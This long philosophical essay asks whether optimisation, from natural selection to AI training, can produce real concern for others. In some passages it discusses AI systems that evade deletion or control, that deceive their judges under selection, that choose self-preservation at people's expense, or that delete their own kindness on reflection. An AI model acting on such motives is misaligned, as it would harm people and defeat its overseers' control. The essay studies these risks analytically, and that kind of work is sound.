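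The rise in donations may not be due to selection. Suppose a model tends to make strategies more generous when rewriting them, adding 5 percentage points to the share donated each time. After nine rewrites the share would be 45 points higher, even if the survivors had been chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out such a bias. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the problem by adding a condition without selection. Its agents also don't know the rules of the market, so they can't plan how to survive.

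In all these experiments, selection acts on written strategies or instructions, and the underlying model's parameters do not change, so if a Claude agent does care about its partners, it already did before the first round.

### Looking inside the network

No behavioural experiment could tell Stich's two mothers apart, but researchers can also record a neural network's internal activity before it answers.

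Mazeika and colleagues used probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's activity, to predict models' choices. In the largest models, probes did this almost as well as utilities calculated from the choices themselves. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review, describes a similar result from Ren and colleagues, who inserted pairs of conversations into the inputs of 56 models, as if the models had taken part in them, and asked which conversation each model preferred. Probes predicted these preferences with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for a formula fitted directly to the choices.

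These probes find information about a preference inside the network as well as in its answers. They don't show what kind of preference it is, because a model that worked out what raters would like, or what a considerate person would say, would also contain information that predicted its choice.

Researchers could learn more by intervening on a model's internal activity. Suppose they found one pattern that tracked how well the user was doing and another that tracked how raters would score the reply. They could suppress the second and see whether the model still helped. This would adapt Batson's method by removing the expected reward inside the network instead of from the situation. If the model kept helping, and stopped only when researchers suppressed the pattern for the user's welfare, an aim of appearing kind would be a poor explanation for its help.

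Imitation would need a separate test, because a model imitating a kind person may represent the user's welfare only to predict what that person would do. Researchers could have the model play a cruel character, since an actor who plays a murderer doesn't hurt the other actors. If the model wrote cruel lines but still refused to delete the user's files when given the means, and the same internal pattern caused the refusal, that would suggest its concern doesn't depend on which character it is playing. But developers also reward models for behaving safely during role-play, so researchers would have to combine this test with the one for ratings.

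### Learning from a species that already cares

Even a perfect test on today's language models could not show that optimisation alone produces concern for others, because these models learn from the writings of people who already care about one another. Parents' letters, novels, medical advice and arguments about justice all describe or express this concern. If a model did care about others, the simplest explanation would be that gradient descent had copied the concern from humans, in whom natural selection, childhood and culture had already produced it.

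The confound applies to bad behaviour as well. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) studies how models choose when preserving themselves would harm people. For a century, people have written stories about machines facing that choice, so a model that chose to survive might be imitating those stories.

So the experiments provide some evidence about whether a trained network can have concern for others, but very little about whether such concern would arise without human examples. Christiano expects that AI systems may be a little kind partly because they imitate people, so for him this confound is a reason for hope. But it makes language models nearly useless as evidence of what other optimisation processes would produce, for instance on another planet.

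### Rewarding kindness directly

Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, proposes making kindness part of what a model learns from. He worries that training on human ratings makes a model appear kind while other drives, such as curiosity, shape what it is really after. He defines kindness as a motivation to maximise another individual's reward, and gives a procedure for conversations:

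1. The model replies to a message.
2. It then writes the reply that the other person would be likely to send back.
3. The program swaps the names in the conversation, so that the person's part appears to be the model's own.
4. The program calculates the reward that the model would have received in the person's place, and trains the model on it.

Hewson reports no experiments with the procedure. It relies on the assumption that other people want what the model wants, which he accepts is far from true. It also leaves out third parties, so a model that is kind to one person might help them hurt someone else.

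Another difficulty is that part of the reward in step 4 is the score that raters would give the person's imagined reply if the model had written it. Suppose a man writes that he has lost his job. The model would earn a high score by saying whatever makes its imaginary version of him write something polite and well phrased, whether or not he is better off. Byrnes's sympathy reward, by contrast, depends on how the other person seems to feel. If Hewson's procedure did produce kind models, it would show that developers can train for kindness, but not that kindness arises when they don't train for it.

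### What a clean test would need

To find out whether optimisation alone can produce concern for others, researchers would have to start with untrained networks and give them no human text. Removing only the passages that show kindness would not be enough, because ordinary words such as "help", "hurt" and "promise" already reflect much of what people think about how to treat each other. The agents would have to learn in a simulated world, as the DeepMind agents with evolved inner rewards did. The researchers could choose a world in which cooperation sometimes benefits an agent, as it did our ancestors, but they would have to select each agent only for its own success. The agents would also have to discover for themselves that others can do well or badly, which the DeepMind agents did not have to do.

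A comparison group would go through the same random changes, but its survivors would be chosen at random, as in the neutral condition of the market study. If concern for others appeared equally often in both groups, selection would not have produced it.

The test should take place in a situation unlike any in training. Suppose the agents have learned to gather food and sometimes share it. An agent comes across a stranger stuck behind an unfamiliar gate, which it can open only by giving up food. It will not meet the stranger again, and no other agent is watching. Opening the gate would be some evidence of concern, though the agent might only dislike the stranger's distress signal. The researchers should also offer a switch that takes little effort to use and turns the signal off but leaves the stranger trapped. An agent that only wants the signal to stop will use the switch, just as a participant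 who wanted only relief would have left Elaine.

Researchers would then examine the internal workings of the agents that opened the gate to see whether their choice depended on a representation of the stranger's situation or on a habit left over from sharing food.

One agent that passed would show that such concern can arise without human examples. To estimate how often it arises, we would need many independent runs in worlds that differ in how much agents depend on each other. If none of a hundred runs in one kind of world produced a caring agent, we could be about 95% confident that fewer than three in a hundred such runs would.

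## Whether concern for others survives reflection and further selection

An agent that gave up food to free a stranger in such a test might still stop caring about strangers later. Even without competitors, it might think about its motives and decide to change them. And even if it never does, the process that shaped it might continue and favour agents that care less.

### Tidying up one's own motives

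Soares thinks that reflection would probably destroy any kindness that training had produced. Training leaves an agent with proxy goals that don't fit together well. An intelligent agent will notice the resulting conflicts and waste and try to put its goals in order. Soares argues that the result depends heavily on how it does this.

Suppose an AI is kind when it thinks about particular people but recommends ruthless strategies when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. It notices the discrepancy and decides that the game theory is right. It now sees its kindness as a confused way of getting allies, whom it could get just as well through a reputation for honesty, so it removes the kindness and relies on the reputation.

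In another of Soares's examples, an AI's kindness applies only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. Many people are similarly inconsistent and would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in front of them but give nothing to save one abroad. Someone who notices this may decide to give more to distant strangers. But the AI could remove the inconsistency equally well by ceasing to care about the people it can see.

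Soares calls these particular stories implausible, but uses them to argue that small differences in how agents reflect can greatly change what they end up wanting, and that the strongest motive doesn't always win. For example, someone who enjoys sneering at a rival group but has a slight doubt about doing so may stop after thinking it over, even though the pleasure was much stronger than the doubt. Reflection makes this person kinder, so it could presumably also strengthen a weak concern for others.

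One commenter, who had reviewed many of the shard theory essays, replied that an agent that already values others, and approves of doing so, will try to avoid changes it expects to remove that value. Similarly, parents would refuse a drug that replaced their affection with an efficient plan for producing grandchildren, because they judge the drug by what they want now. Another commenter asked what standard Soares's agent was using. If the agent's ultimate desires change, it is doing more than finding better means to the same ends, and something must determine which new desires it adopts.

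Soares assumes that an agent may settle its conflicts by a standard that doesn't come from its kindness, such as consistency or success in bargaining. The reply assumes that the agent judges each change by everything it currently wants, including the welfare of others, and can foresee the change's effects.

If the second assumption is right, an agent that learns that its kindness arose as a way to win allies has no reason to give it up, because the history of a desire doesn't determine what the desire is for. An agent that wanted other people's welfare only in order to have allies might sensibly drop that desire, but it never cared about others for their own sake.

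Even so, an agent may choose to delete its concern for others if that concern is weak. Suppose an AI gives other people's welfare a third of the weight it gives its own, and could delete this concern. If the AI would gain 2 units of welfare by deleting it and other people would lose 9, the AI counts their loss as 3 and refuses. If it would gain 4 units instead, it deletes the concern, even though it took their loss into account.

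The camera example is harder to answer. An AI probably won't have a smiling person in view while it redesigns itself. If its kindness affects its thinking only when somebody is there, the kindness won't influence the decision about whether to remove it. The commenter who defended the stability of altruism accepted that connecting a value to an agent's reflection firmly enough to make it permanent is probably difficult. There may be a dangerous period between acquiring the value and approving of it. Children feel sympathy years before they can ask whether to keep it, and most keep it. But an AI might be able to simply delete a motive, which people can't do.

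### Selection among agents that can calculate

Christiano conceded that further training could remove an AI system's kindness if the system could tell when being kind lowered its score. Suppose, for example, that kindness gains an agent 2 units on nine occasions out of ten and loses it 3 on the tenth. An agent that can't tell these occasions apart does best by always being kind, and gets 15 units in total. A selfish agent that can tell them apart is kind nine times and gets 18. Selection therefore favours general kindness only until selfish agents that can tell the occasions apart appear.

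### How a small cost adds up

How quickly selection removes concern for others depends on how much that concern costs. Suppose two lineages start at the same size. The selfish one doubles in every generation. The generous one spends a share *s* of its growth on others, so it multiplies by 2 − *s*. After *t* generations, the size of the generous lineage divided by the size of the selfish one is

(1 − *s*/2)^*t*

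The table gives the generous lineage's share of the whole population.

| Generations | *s* = 1% | *s* = one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 37.7% | 49.999% |
| 1,000 | 0.66% | 49.99% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically none | 37.8% |
| 10,000,000 | Practically none | 0.67% |

At a share of 1%, the generous lineage halves relative to the selfish one every 138 generations. At one in a million, the share Christiano used in estimating human kindness, each halving takes about 1.4 million generations.

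The table assumes constant growth, which can't last. After 266 doublings, a lineage that started as a single atom would need more atoms than the observable universe is thought to contain. If growth stopped at that point and each lineage kept what it had, the generous lineage would have 21% of the total at the higher cost and almost exactly half at the lower cost.

If the lineages could still take resources from each other, the generous one would keep shrinking. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reviews the standard model, in which each type's share of a population depends on how fast the types reproduce and how often offspring differ from their parents, whether the population as a whole grows or shrinks.

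The table also assumes perfect copying. If one offspring in 100,000 instead switches from selfish to generous or the other way round, generosity no longer vanishes. When generosity lowers reproductive success by 1%, the generous share settles at about 0.2%. When it lowers reproductive success by only one part in a million, the share stays at about 49%, because copying errors produce new generous individuals faster than selection removes them.

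The assumptions that generosity brings no return and that nobody polices selfishness matter even more. If using 1% of its growth to help others brought the generous lineage 1.5% extra growth, through trade or trust, it would make up about 92% of the population after a thousand generations. It would also outgrow the selfish lineage if punishment by other lineages cut the selfish lineage's growth by more than 1%. Under most of Millidge's conditions for cooperative values, such as roughly equal power and the policing of cheats, one or both of these assumptions fail.

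### Whether good values carry an inherent cost

The generous lineage in the example gives as it grows, but it could instead grow as fast as its rival and give everything away at the end. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this possibility in a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete.

Carlsmith first sets aside some easier problems. Humans will probably be unable to compete with advanced AI as workers, but their values could still do well if AI systems worked on their behalf, just as a loving parent can hire a guard to protect a child. Both sides in an arms race waste resources and would gain from an agreement to stop, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better ways of making agreements will help.

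He thinks it is a harder problem if good values are themselves a disadvantage. Under what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, they aren't, because a good agent can gain resources in the same ways as a ruthless one and differ only in how it uses them. For example, an agent that wants to help people and one that wants paperclips can build the same factories for a century.

The assumption fails if the ruthless agent wants only to grow. Carlsmith imagines agents he calls "locusts" that burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wanted the galaxy for people, or even for paperclips, would not do this. Such an agent also couldn't negotiate an end to the waste, because there is nothing the locusts would rather do with the galaxy.

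He listed other ways good agents might be at a disadvantage. They may refuse to lie or to use a strategy that involves great suffering. They may have to protect fragile human bodies, and may put more resources into making sure their successors share their values. Waiting until the end is also a poor plan for anyone who cares about people who are hungry now.

Competition could change what agents want as well as which agents survive. Carlsmith suggests that agents may gain an advantage if they begin to want power for its own sake, and not only as a means. Their instrumental desire for power would then have become an ultimate one, as Tom's desire to run did.

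Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption "may well be false in important ways". He doesn't estimate the size of the disadvantage, and in the growth example a 1% disadvantage has very different results from a one-in-a-million disadvantage. As a remedy, he considers preventing agents that want only growth from arising or becoming strong. He finds this frightening too, because an authority powerful enough to do it could become a tyranny or stop all further learning and change.

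### Hanson on ruthless competition

The economist Robin Hanson argues that the strongest selection has usually come from the parts of life that people call evil. Early humans developed norms in favour of sharing and against fighting or forming factions. On his account, people became more intelligent mainly by learning to appear to follow these norms while secretly plotting with allies. War then drove most cultural change among farmers, and capitalism has driven most of it since industrialisation.

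Hanson also thinks areas of life under strong selection tend to reshape those under weaker selection. For example, religions in farming societies came to support wars, and early industrial societies relaxed norms that restricted moneymaking. In his account, competition between nations became a stronger force from about 1900 and limited both capitalism and culture. Since the Second World War, a fast-changing culture driven by activists has limited both nations and capitalism. He thinks the areas of life that capitalism doesn't run have probably been drifting throughout the industrial era towards values that can't sustain themselves, because selection on those areas is too weak. He expects capitalism to correct this eventually, perhaps after a long and painful decline, and hopes people can preserve some of what they cherish by combining it with values that compete well.

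Hanson only sketches this history and doesn't measure how strong selection was in any of these periods. Ruthless competition between groups can also favour real concern within them. In Darwin's example, a tribe whose members were ready to die for one another would defeat its rivals. Such people might care deeply about their comrades and not at all about the enemy's children. Hanson's history is therefore a better reason to doubt that concern for outsiders will last than to doubt that any concern will.

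Hanson thinks people would still enforce some norms that limit the damage from competition, even in a future dominated by capitalism.

### Breeders and open ecosystems

People who control which AI systems get copied can keep a kind system even if its kindness would make it less able to spread on its own, just as a farmer can keep an animal that would not survive in the wild. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this a "breeder" scenario in *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The paper contrasts the breeder scenario, in which humans set the selection criterion and control reproduction, with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which AI systems spread in an open environment and whatever helps them spread becomes more common.

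Developers already breed AI systems in this sense when they generate many versions of a prompt or program and keep the best. Tierra, a computer world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago, is a small example of an ecosystem. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and nobody scored them. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts that parasites evolved that used their neighbours' copying instructions instead of their own. Hosts evolved resistance. Cooperative programs also appeared, but cheats then invaded them. Müller and his co-authors regard selfish behaviour as the default in such an ecosystem. Tierra's programs had no desires, so they provide evidence about behaviour but not about motives.

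Müller and his co-authors also warn that imperfect attempts to control evolving AI would favour systems that can evade control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in 10,000 can evade deletion, and each clean-up deletes 99% of the others. If all the survivors multiply at the same rate after each clean-up, the evaders make up about 1% of the population after the first, half after the second and 99% after the third.

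The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees that an uncontrolled AI ecosystem would be dangerous but doubts that one is close. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, selects agents mainly by their scores on tests that people chose. Müller and his co-authors object that many users and companies now copy and modify AI systems, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry answers that dog breeding was still domestication, even though thousands of people did it without a central plan. People may breed AI systems to be addictive or to attack computers, but he attributes the resulting harm to human intentions rather than blind selection.

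They also disagree about the effects of breeding for intelligence. Müller and his co-authors point out that an animal's fur colour or the taste of its milk doesn't help it escape the farmer, whereas greater intelligence might help an AI escape. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. Boudry's comparison is weak because a chess program considers only moves on a board, while general-purpose systems can reason about the people who control them.

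Another difficulty with breeding for kindness is that breeders mostly see behaviour. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that judging complex systems by their behaviour limits the search for rare but catastrophic failures. If a system betrayed its users in one conversation out of a million, a test of 10,000 conversations would have only about a 1% chance of revealing it.

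Harris reaches a related result in a model where AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each line of descent gets. If a system's share depends on how useful it really is plus how well it deceives its judges, selection favours both usefulness and deception. He suggests that people could reduce the risk by using objective tests instead of human judgement. This might work for writing correct code, but no one yet has an objective test of whether a system cares about anybody, and selecting systems only for their code would not select for kindness.

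In Harris's model, systems can design their successors rather than producing them through small random changes, as in biology, so a system that cared about others could try to make its successors care too. But Harris proves that if there is an upper limit to fitness, and every system has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of faithful copies, the population will come to consist of the fittest systems it can reach. If caring lowers fitness, fitter systems will therefore displace even a lineage that passes it on perfectly.

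According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, *Evolvable AI* calls for people to keep complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators first need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

If that control failed, kindness that people had bred into AI systems might last for a while. One reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs, which breed without human control, still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. But a generation of dogs takes a year or more, while a program that copied itself every hour would go through a thousand generations in six weeks. In the growth example, that is enough time for a lineage that spent 1% of its growth on others to fall from half the population to less than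 1%.

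## Whether a process without values can produce real ones

Whether concern for others can last matters only if it is real. Some people think a blind process such as natural selection can produce only an imitation of it. In *The Missing Rung*, the blogger jdrucker argues that every evolutionary explanation of helping involves a payoff, so selection produces self-interest "wearing the costume of selflessness". jdrucker adds that explaining how we came to feel that cruelty is wrong doesn't oblige us to avoid it.

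The claim that creatures shaped by selection don't really have other-regarding values is separate from the claim that values with such an origin aren't binding on anyone. A sadist really values other people's pain, although most of us think he is wrong to, so an agent can have values that are real but mistaken.

The argument about payoffs repeats the mistake of inferring selfish people from selfish genes. The payoff is reproductive, and the helper doesn't have to want it. But if selection has no purposes, it is hard to see how it could give purposes to anything else, and this is a more serious reason to doubt that evolved caring is real.

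### A robot that protects its owner

In the 1980s the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a thought experiment about this. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to provide them. You could install it somewhere with plenty of sun and water, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule and keep you alive while you sleep.

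Since you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own decisions. It must find energy and notice and avoid dangers. It must also deal with robots that carry other sleepers and compete for the same supplies, sometimes by forming alliances with them. To do this, it has to set itself secondary goals, some of which may take a century to achieve. Dennett points out that these goals could turn out badly for you. Another robot might persuade yours to abandon its mission and serve some other cause, even if doing so destroys it.

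Many philosophers would say that the robot doesn't really want anything. They distinguish original purposes, which a thing has in its own right, from derived purposes, which it has only because someone gave them to it. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because people make and use it for that. On this view the robot's purposes are derived too, and it only behaves as if it had plans.

Dennett replies that people are in the same position as the robot. Dawkins described organisms as "survival machines" for their genes, and we exist because bodies and brains like ours passed on their genes. If the robot's purposes are unreal because they derive from its builder's, ours are unreal too, because they derive from natural selection. Dennett thinks it more reasonable to conclude that purposes can be both derived and real. People can ignore spreading their genes and choose other aims, much as the robot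 can join another robot's cause.

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed the idea of survival machines as too radical, even though the biology behind it was not controversial. But the biology explains only how we came to exist, so his critics could accept all of it and still deny that this history gives our thoughts and desires their meaning.

The comparison also breaks down, as Dennett acknowledges, because the robot's builder had a conscious plan, while selection has no foresight and represents nothing. He answers that reasons can exist before anyone is able to think of them. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, and there is a reason for this, although the chick presumably has no idea of it. Creatures that can represent their reasons and plan ahead came much later. Dennett even says that if any purposes are original,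 they are selection's. His argument requires only that a process with no purposes can produce creatures that have them, and this stronger claim relies on the picture of selection as an agent that Okasha distrusts.

### Searle on borrowed purposes

The philosopher John Searle denied that a thing can get a real purpose in this way. *Screwdriver Philosophy* (Kroes, 2003) quotes his view that functions "are never intrinsic but are always observer relative". It explains that intrinsic features, such as an electron's mass and charge, exist whether or not anyone is conscious of them. A screwdriver, however, is a screwdriver only because people use it as one. Searle thought the heart's function also depends on observers. The heart does make blood circulate, but when we call this its function, we add something of our own because we value life and survival.

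Weber (2017), in *How objective are biological functions?*, replies that a claim about a function relates a part, what it does, the kind of system it belongs to, and a goal such as survival. Once we specify the goal, the claim is objectively true or false. For example, the heart's pumping helps a rat survive even if we would all prefer the rat dead. But this doesn't explain why survival is the goal that matters, since the same pumping also helps the rat's tapeworms. Defenders of selected effects can explain this by pointing to the history that left rats with hearts.

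Searle nevertheless thought that human love is real. He held that brains produce thoughts and desires biologically, much as stomachs digest food, and that these thoughts and desires have intrinsic meaning. On his view, selection can produce a brain that really cares about someone. He and Dennett therefore agree that evolved creatures can have real values, but disagree about whether the robot can. Searle would say that the robot only acts as if it wanted to protect you, and that running the right program could never change this. Anyone who shares his view will have the same doubt about a trained neural network, even if it behaves kindly.

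### What a parent's love is about

Dennett's side still has to explain how a desire can be about one thing and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories in which a mental state's content, or what it is about, depends at least partly on functions. In these theories, a thing's functions are usually the effects it was selected for.

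Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the idea with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. When a vervet hears one of these calls, it looks up. This is useful if an eagle is overhead, so the call means "eagle", even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. A state inside one monkey's head can get its meaning in the same way, from the circumstances in which the behaviour it guides would succeed. The content of a desire is the result that desires of that kind have the function of bringing about.

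On these theories, a desire's history helps determine its content. This seems to revive an old problem, because if a desire is for whatever effect led selection to preserve it, a parent's love for a child may "really" be a desire for more copies of the parent's genes.

Papineau avoids this conclusion with an idea from Karen Neander. The heart pumps blood, which carries oxygen round the body, which keeps the animal alive and allows it to breed. Selection kept hearts for all of these effects. But if the lungs fail and the blood carries no oxygen, the heart has still done its job. Its specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have when we divide the body into parts such as the heart. Similarly, the specific job of thirst is to get water into the body, and it has done that job even if the stomach is diseased and the water does the person no good.

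The same reasoning applies to a father whose daughter grows up healthy and happy and decides not to have children. He will have no grandchildren through her, but his love for her has not failed, because it was directed at her wellbeing.

The best reason to think the job doesn't stop even earlier, for instance at getting the father out of bed, is probably that his love can lead him to do many different things, depending on what he thinks is wrong. Her being well is the result they all have in common.

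Ruth Millikan also thinks that a conscious purpose has a function that matches its conscious content. Millikan (2021), in *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes*, discusses the fear that explanations based on genes will replace those based on what people believe and want, and she distinguishes the purposes of genes from those of people. These purposes can conflict within one body. When an optician puts drops in a woman's eye, the purpose of her blink reflex is to keep things out, but she is trying to hold the eye open. According to Metapsychology's *Varieties of Meaning*, a review of one of her books, Millikan sees no principled line between a person's "real" purposes and merely biological ones. If she is right, a father isn't secretly trying to spread his genes, just as the woman isn't secretly trying to blink.

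According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to these theories is that functions are too indeterminate to fix what a mental state is about. The standard example is the frog that snaps at small dark things, and parental love raises a similar question. We could say that parental love is for one's biological offspring or for whichever child one is raising. These were nearly always the same child in our ancestors' lives, but they differ if a hospital accidentally swaps two babies. Dennett accepts that when two accounts of a function are equally well supported, there is no fact about which is right. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, replies that such gaps are local and leave most contents fairly definite. She adds that history can be perfectly definite even where our evidence about it is poor.

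This indeterminacy may not matter much for the question of altruism, because both descriptions of parental love are about a child's welfare, not gene copies or the parent's own comfort. But the theories can't show that a particular mother has this kind of love. Selection could instead have given her a desire for her own comfort, as Stich imagined, which would be satisfied as soon as she felt better.

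A stranger objection is that, on this view, a creature without a history would have no desires. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled an exact copy of a loving mother, the copy would love nobody, because its brain states would have no history of selection. Millikan answers that such creatures don't exist, and that we would be foolish to trust one. Suppose you could see only a small corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks on it matched the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm only if you thought somebody had drawn a map. Similarly, she argues, we can expect a creature that has acted sensibly so far to continue only if selection, or something selection produced, designed it to.

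On her account, selection makes real purposes possible, so their blind origin is no reason to doubt them. The map example, however, shows only that we couldn't predict the copy's behaviour. If the copy kept comforting her baby for thirty years, many people would find it hard to believe that she never loved him.

### Street's dilemma

Even if people really care about one another, they could be wrong to do so. Many people think we ought to help a drowning child regardless of how we feel about it. Philosophers call this realism about value, the view that at least some facts about what is good, or what we have reason to do, don't depend on anyone's attitudes.

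Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realism about value fits badly with evolution. Nearly everywhere, people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should repay kindness, and that altruists deserve praise. Creatures that thought the opposite, and so harmed those who helped them and punished altruists, would leave few descendants. Street thinks people inherit basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than whole moral judgements. Chimpanzees seem to share these tendencies, which humans later turned into judgements through language and reflection.

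A realist therefore has to explain how selection's influence relates to the moral facts. If they are unrelated, our values could be correct only by a remarkable coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The realist can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral facts. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks it is a bad one. An ancestor who could see the edge of a cliff did better because there really was an edge. But parents who felt they should look after their children did better because the children survived, and saying that the parents were also right adds nothing to the explanation.

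Some realists defend the hypothesis that our moral attitudes track moral facts. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it are flawed and that it may be true. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, considers two cases. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, selection has given us roughly the right values, because it made us seek pleasure and avoid pain, and also made us think pleasure good and pain bad. If not, our values are badly mistaken, and a realist should admit it. Skarsaune concludes that evolution gives realists no new reason to worry. The argument shows that realism is consistent with evolution, but it doesn't establish which case we are in.

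Street's own solution is to give up realism. She describes constructivism, a view on which a person has a reason to do something if they would still judge that they did after reflecting fully. Selection gave us many of our starting values, and what is true for us depends on what those values commit us to, so there is no coincidence to explain. People can still make mistakes, since a man who thinks he owes strangers nothing may have other values that commit him to helping them. But an agent that wanted only to make titanium cubes, and still wanted only this after reflecting as carefully as possible, would have no reason to care about us. On this view, we and creatures enough like us have reason to care about others, but not every agent does.

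Street starts from the premise that selection has shaped what people really value, so the argument does not support the idea that evolved caring is an imitation.

### Nagel's doubt

Thomas Nagel agreed with Street that realism and a Darwinian account of our values conflict, but in 2012 he drew the opposite conclusion. He was more confident that pain is really bad than that natural selection could fully explain our values, so he inferred that the Darwinian account must be wrong or incomplete. Selection can explain why animals avoid pain, but the explanation would work equally well if pain were not bad in itself. Nagel suggested that nature may tend to produce creatures that can recognise value, even though no one designed it to.

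The main answer is that moral realism and natural selection don't have the same kind of support. Pain would seem undeniably bad to any creature that had evolved to avoid it, whether or not there are moral facts independent of us, so our certainty that it is bad is poor evidence for realism. The evidence for natural selection comes from fossils, genomes and experiments, and doesn't depend on what seems obvious to us about value. We can also agree that pain is bad without being realists, since Street argues only against the realist account of why it is bad. Another problem is that nobody knows how Nagel's proposed tendency would work.

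He also doubts whether we can recognise facts about value, but a mother can care about her son's pain for his sake even if there are no such facts.

### Debunking and AI alignment

Arguments like Street's are called evolutionary debunking arguments. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain them with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any good reason to hold it.

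Some debunking arguments target particular values and could make people more altruistic. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines selfish values but not impartial concern for everyone. François Jaquet argues that it undermines our preference for our own species. The same reasoning might undermine a parent's special concern for their own child, which selection explains better than almost anything else we value.

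Dale and Saad think that AI developers have to deal with these arguments, whether or not they are sound. If evolution has left all our values without justification, it is unclear which values a developer should give an AI. Telling it to follow "the true moral theory" doesn't solve the problem, because that decision is itself a value judgement. Constructivism, the view that morality depends on our attitudes, may not solve it either. Evolution might also have distorted our beliefs about whether that view is true. And if people would give up a moral belief on learning how it evolved, then constructivism implies that the facts about its evolution count against it.

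An AI might also discover debunking arguments on its own and change its values. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing the relevant facts from its training data, since the facts are scattered everywhere. The AI might notice the gap and infer that someone had hidden a good reason for it to change. Training it to accept only some debunking arguments is also risky. If it learned to reject prejudice against other species because the prejudice has tribal origins, it might reject the importance of friends and family on the same grounds. It could also apply a debunking argument to its own values, because it would know that people had selected them.

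Debunking arguments challenge beliefs, so how much they endanger an AI's concern for others probably depends on whether that concern rests on a belief. A mother's love for her baby doesn't depend on a theory about where that love came from, but a man who helps strangers only because he believes it is an objective duty might stop if he lost that belief.

Dale and Saad recommend that an AI should change its values too little rather than too much in response to such arguments, since people can correct excessive caution later but might not survive the opposite mistake. They propose a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In their illustration, three copies of GPT-4, a 2023 model, play a utilitarian, a believer in moral rules and a defender of common-sense morality. The experimenters show them invented evidence that our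 belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to moral facts. They then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against saves the person.

If each member independently had a one in ten chance of being persuaded, all three would vote to kill one time in a thousand. But copies of the same model may well fall for the same argument, so the real risk could be much closer to one in ten. The proposal also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which Dale and Saad accept is not true of an AI driving a car.

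### The argument from existence

Whatever the answer about moral truth, there is a simple argument that optimisation can produce agents who care about others for their own sake:

1. Some people have other-regarding values.
2. Natural selection produced people, including the abilities and tendencies from which those values develop.
3. Nothing that already had values put these values into the process.
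4. Natural selection is an optimisation process.
5. Therefore at least one optimisation process has produced agents with other-regarding values, starting from none.

An egoist will reject the first premise, which relies on evidence such as Batson's. The premise also requires that a process without values can produce real ones, but both Dennett and Searle would grant this for human beings.

The second premise doesn't require selection to have favoured caring itself. Concern for strangers could be a by-product of parental care, or something people learn because they have a certain kind of brain. If so, selection produced it only with the help of childhood and culture. Culture doesn't refute the third premise, because the line of parents teaching their children to be kind goes back to ancestors that valued nothing. People who believe that God gave us our moral sense will reject the third premise,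 and Nagel would say that selection needed help from some further tendency in nature.

The argument doesn't depend on our values being correct, so Street's dilemma doesn't affect it. But it applies to gradient descent only if nothing essential to human caring is unique to living brains or to the way natural selection works. Searle would deny this, and Soares would say that the details of human brains and human history matter a great deal.

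Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only that such values are possible. One case is compatible with almost any view of how common they are. It doesn't show that selection produces them reliably, since selection also produced people who care about nobody. It also doesn't show that anyone could produce them on purpose, because nobody was trying to. Someone who had only watched lightning start a forest fire would know that fire was possible but not how to make it.
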